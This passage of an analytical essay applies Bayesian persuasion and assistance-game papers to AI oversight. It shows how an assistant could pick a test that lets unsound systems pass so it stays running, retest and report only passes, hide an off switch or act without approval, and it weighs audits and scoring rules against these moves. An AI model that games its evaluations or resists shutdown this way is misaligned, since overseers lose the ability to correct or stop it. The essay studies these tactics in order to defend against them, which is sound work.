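The simplest rule forbids the assistant to say anything false, including through displays such as a "heater on" light. The assistant can't claim that the dead panel in case A works, or present a dummy as an off switch. The rule depends on someone being able to check the assistant's statements. It also allows the assistant to stay silent, so the assistant doesn't have to correct a person who already trusts a dead panel or reveal a hidden off switch.

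True statements can also steer someone who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the full result to a judge. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can get convictions 60% of the time by choosing the right investigation, even though the judge knows how and why he chose it.

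The same numbers apply to an assistant under review. Suppose that 30% of assistants are sound, meaning that they do what people ask, and that a person keeps hers running only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. If a test fully revealed whether the assistant was sound, she would keep it running 30% of the time. But the assistant chooses the test, and it picks one that every sound assistant passes, along with 3/7 of the unsound ones. The chance of a pass is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half the assistants that pass are sound, which just meets her standard, so she keeps hers running 60% of the time.

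Nobody has lied to her, and she has made no mistake. Her confidence is 50% after a pass and 0% after a fail, and the average, weighted by the probability of each result, is the 30% she started with. Correct reasoning guarantees this average but doesn't otherwise limit what the assistant can lead her to believe.

The test also doesn't help her. Without it she would switch the assistant off and be right 70% of the time. With it she is right whenever the assistant fails (40% of the time) and in half the cases where it passes (another 30%), so she is still right 70% of the time. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) proves a more general result for an AI that wants a person to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the AI's best strategy leaves her no more accurate than before. If they are related, she may gain, but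 her expected number of correct answers rises by at most half.

An assistant scored on real capacity has a reason to choose such a test. In the off-switch example, a period is worth 3 bits with the assistant on, even if the assistant is unsound, and 1 bit with it off. If the person decides whether to switch it off after seeing the result, the next period is worth an average of 1.6 bits with full disclosure and 2.2 bits with the chosen test.

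She can defend herself by setting a higher standard before the assistant chooses the test. If she insists on being 90% sure, the assistant can let at most 1 in 21 unsound systems pass.

| What she has to go on | She keeps it running | She decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| Assistant's test, 50% standard | 60% | 70% |
| Assistant's test, 90% standard | 33% | 97% |

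This defence works only if she knows how often unsound systems pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does, and that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result. A ban on false statements guarantees neither condition. Suppose an unsound assistant's test result varies by chance between runs. The assistant could take the test up to three times and report a pass if it got one. If she thought it had taken the test only once, she would keep it running 87% of the time, even though every report she received was true.

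### Requiring full disclosure

A duty to disclose everything would rule out selective testing. It would also require the assistant to tell the person in case B that her other three buttons work, and to reveal the secret off switch. But she would have to absorb everything the AI knows, which *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) notes would be a very large amount of information, so in practice the assistant has to select what to disclose. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats an algorithm's choice of which facts to show as a signalling problem of the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow studied. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which uses their theory to test how well language models persuade, explains that a persuader's best strategy is often partial transparency.

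An assistant with good motives can still select what information a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps. Each of them sees only part of the world, and only the person knows what the goals are. The assistant counts as interfering with her observations if it gives her less information than it could have given with an otherwise equivalent action. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues find three reasons why it might do so.

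One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a person sees is that it knows something it has no other way to tell her. In the paper's example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a program for computing on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list, so its best option is to remove the incompatible ones. If it could send her a message, it would not need to interfere. If she knows its rule for removing entries, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one.

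The assistant might also have reason to mislead her to find out what she wants. Suppose it needs to know whether she prefers computers built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but both computers on offer use ordinary processors. It can make one look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. This reason also disappears if she can state her preference, and a ban on false displays would forbid this anyway.

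The last reason is that people make mistakes, which applies even when both sides can talk freely. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She can learn which is better and by how much from a full manual, but only which is better from a short summary. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when the settings differ less in value. For one level of error, she picks the better setting 98% of the time with the summary. With the manual, she picks it 73% of the time when the difference is small and almost always when it is large. Her choice is therefore worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

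That is an advantage of less than 2%, and it depends on a model of error that Emmons and colleagues have not tested on people. Their simulation of a person choosing among five products is more concerning. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which amounted to choosing for her. So an assistant that underestimated her competence would hide too many products.

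If a user knows the assistant's policy, interference leaves her less certain but not systematically wrong, because she can allow for what the assistant might have left out. But few users know their assistant's policy. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell people when they interfere and let them override the interference.

Partial disclosure can also change who makes the decision. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

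| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for her approval, they can average at most 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking and waits only when the code is for the new one, they average 1.75. So even an assistant that shares her goals will sometimes bypass her. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2.

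If the assistant can tell her everything it knows, it can therefore always defer safely. But Garber and colleagues show that giving her somewhat more information, or adding a limited communication channel between them, can make the assistant defer less under the best joint strategy. These changes never make the outcome worse by the pair's shared goals, but they may reduce her power to stop the assistant. This model has a single round and no penalty for consulting her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) sets out a repeated version in which she incurs a penalty each time she oversees a decision.

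A more workable duty would cover a short, fixed list of controls, including the off switch. For everything else, the assistant would have to say when it had shortened something and how to see the rest. This would fix the problem in the off-switch example without giving the user too much detail, but it assumes that the designers know in advance which controls matter.

### Comparing her views with what they would have been

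Another kind of rule penalises the assistant for leaving a person with views she would not have held if it had done nothing. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a version of this for people's values:

Score = empowerment × similarity

Harms defines empowerment as the increase in a person's power compared with the AI doing nothing, rather than as a channel capacity. He measures power by how much better things turn out, by the person's own values, when her action expresses those values than when it expresses values drawn at random. In his example, a queen orders her dinner. The more reliably her servants carry out her orders, the more power she has. If they ignore her orders and read her wishes from her body language, her power is zero, even though she gets the dinner she wanted.

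Similarity compares the values she is likely to have under the AI's plan with those she would have had if it had done nothing. It is 1 when the two are the same and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Without this factor, the AI would brainwash her if doing so increased her power.

Harms called the factor too simple. He admitted that it discourages an AI from helping people develop their values in ways they would welcome, even by discussing the history of philosophy. He also agreed with a reader that it would stop the AI from protecting someone against manipulation by others, since that manipulation would have succeeded if the AI had done nothing. He suggested that comparing the AI's plan with only a brief pause would reduce this problem. A year later he withdrew the formula because its measure of power subtracts one outcome from another, so an AI could raise the score by making things terrible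 whenever a person's actions matched her values, as they normally do.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that Harms understated how bad the comparison is, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only what a person values for its own sake. The AI could tell her that a shop was closed, which would change her plans but not her values, but it should not change how much she cared about pigs by telling her harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the problem, but he still thought the distinction too abstract to build into the kind of AI he studies, whose motivations would loosely resemble those of a human brain.

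Harms's reply allows ordinary teaching, but it also removes any protection for a person's beliefs about her options. Falsely telling her that the shop is closed doesn't change her values, so the similarity factor permits that too. Only the empowerment factor could discourage the lie.

Extending the similarity factor to beliefs about options brings back the original difficulty. An assistant would lose score for persuading someone that a panel she knows is dead now works, which fixes case A if she starts out with the truth. But it would also lose score for telling her about the working buttons in case B or the secret off switch. Because the score multiplies power by similarity, teaching can still score above zero. In case B, explaining the three buttons added 1.32 bits of individual power. If that left her beliefs only 30% similar to what they would have been, the explanation would still score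 0.40. The assistant would teach her if no other action scored higher, but it would prefer any favour that added more than 0.40 bits and taught her nothing.

Byrnes also considers comparing her views with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. He doubts that such reflection always has a well-defined result. This doubt is weaker for beliefs about what buttons do, because reflection would lead her to what they actually do. For these beliefs, the comparison is equivalent to the divergence penalty.

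Byrnes criticises Cannell too, for ignoring the fact that an AI can change what people want. Cannell replied that an AI that maximised human empowerment might still manipulate people, because that might be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He wrote that any approach to alignment faces this trade-off, and compared it to the relationship between parents and children. If he is right, then even with a perfect measure of empowerment, designers would have to either add a separate limit on manipulation or accept some manipulation.

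### Indifference to what she decides

An assistant has no reason to slant the information it gives a person if it gains nothing from her decision. Byrnes describes an AI that provides relevant information but has no preference about what people end up wanting. For beliefs about options, the designer could calculate the score as though nothing the assistant said would change what the person did.

This fixes the problem in the off-switch example. Under the real-control score, a working switch was worth 6 bits if she didn't know about it and 5.50 if she did, because she might use it. With the new calculation, it is worth 6 bits either way, while having no switch is worth 5.61. The assistant would keep the switch, and telling her about it would not lower its score. It would also have no reason to choose a test that lets unsound systems pass, because its score would no longer depend on whether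 she kept it running.

The calculation assumes that the designer can separate the effects of the assistant's words from those of its other actions. It also leads the assistant to ignore the effects of its words, so the assistant would not account for the danger of telling a toddler how to unlatch the gate at the top of the stairs.

Byrnes objects that an indifferent AI would also be a bad teacher. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer explanation, which it can't do without caring whether she understands. He argues that an AI that works to improve people's understanding is also influencing their desires, since people's beliefs affect what they want.

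One reader of his post suggested a compromise: the AI would try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments but would not try to change their conclusions, even if they rejected an argument they understood. This rule is easier to apply to beliefs about what a button does than to philosophical beliefs. An assistant could earn credit when the person can correctly say what the off switch does, whether or not she presses it. That would fix case B and give the assistant a positive reason to mention the switch.

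Both parts of the compromise are necessary. Rewarding understanding alone would not help in the testing example, where the person understands the chosen test perfectly and still makes the decision the assistant wants. Indifference alone would leave the person in case B uninformed.

### Checks outside the objective

All these rules become less reliable if the assistant supplies the evidence that it follows them. Outside checks avoid this problem, but they have received much less theoretical attention than the measures. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training AI systems to put people's ability to guide and correct them above everything else. They list audits and transparency logs among the safeguards such systems would need, but do not specify how an audit would work.

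The most direct check is for someone else to press the buttons. An independent test fixes case A and exposes the dummy switch, provided the tester sees the real result without relying on the assistant and the assistant can't behave differently during tests. Random sampling is a poor way to test the most important controls. If the only dummy among 100 controls is the emergency stop, testing ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it, so the tester should always include the stop.

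The tester's independence matters as much as the test. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official body that usually reports honestly but sometimes issues whatever message a leader chooses, and the audience can't tell which has happened. Suppose an independent tester always identifies unsound assistants, but the assistant can turn the report into a pass one time in ten. An assistant that passes is then 81% likely to be sound, and the person decides correctly 93% of the time. If the assistant can control the report three times in seven, the person decides correctly only 70% of the time, the same as with the test the assistant chose for itself.

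A second assistant with different interests could serve as a check, as Gemini did for Allan Brooks. Yachbes and Tardos describe work by Collina and colleagues (2025) on people who consult several AIs, each misaligned in a different way. Competition among the AIs can serve a person almost as well as a perfectly aligned AI would, but only if her interests are roughly a blend of theirs. Two assistants that both score higher when she leaves them running would not provide this check.

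Hidden options require a different kind of audit, which compares what the assistant told people with a full list of what they could have done. This fixes case B and the secret off switch. It assumes that someone other than the assistant can draw up the list, which is feasible for a program's settings but not for a person's career choices. The audit should look for patterns as well as omissions. An assistant that regularly recommends new tools but rarely mentions how to close an account may be selecting options by their effect on its score.

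If the score includes an audit penalty, the penalty has to be large. Hiding the off switch scored half a bit higher than disclosing it, so if an audit detects a hidden switch one time in ten, the penalty must be more than 5 bits to outweigh that gain. The audit must also require that a switch exists, because having no switch scored higher than having one she knew about. But the penalty also gives the assistant a reason to do the minimum needed to pass, for instance by mentioning the switch once in a long message.

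A designer can reduce this problem by scoring the assistant using beliefs it cannot influence, such as a record of the person's expectations that someone else made before the assistant said anything. If the person trusts the labels, the assistant can raise her goal attainment in case A only by repairing the dead buttons so that they work as labeled, and in case C only by rewiring the panel to match its labels. But this also removes the reward for explaining the three buttons in case B. If the score is the mismatch measure M, the assistant would do best to disconnect those buttons, because it could no longer bring the beliefs used for scoring into line with the panel.

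So explanations need their own score. A few days after the assistant explains the controls, someone else could ask the user what a few of them do, choosing the questions at random but always including the off switch. Because the assistant couldn't coach her just before each question, it would have to explain the controls well enough for her to remember them. This works only if she is willing to answer occasional questions, and she may not want to, since she uses the assistant to save effort.
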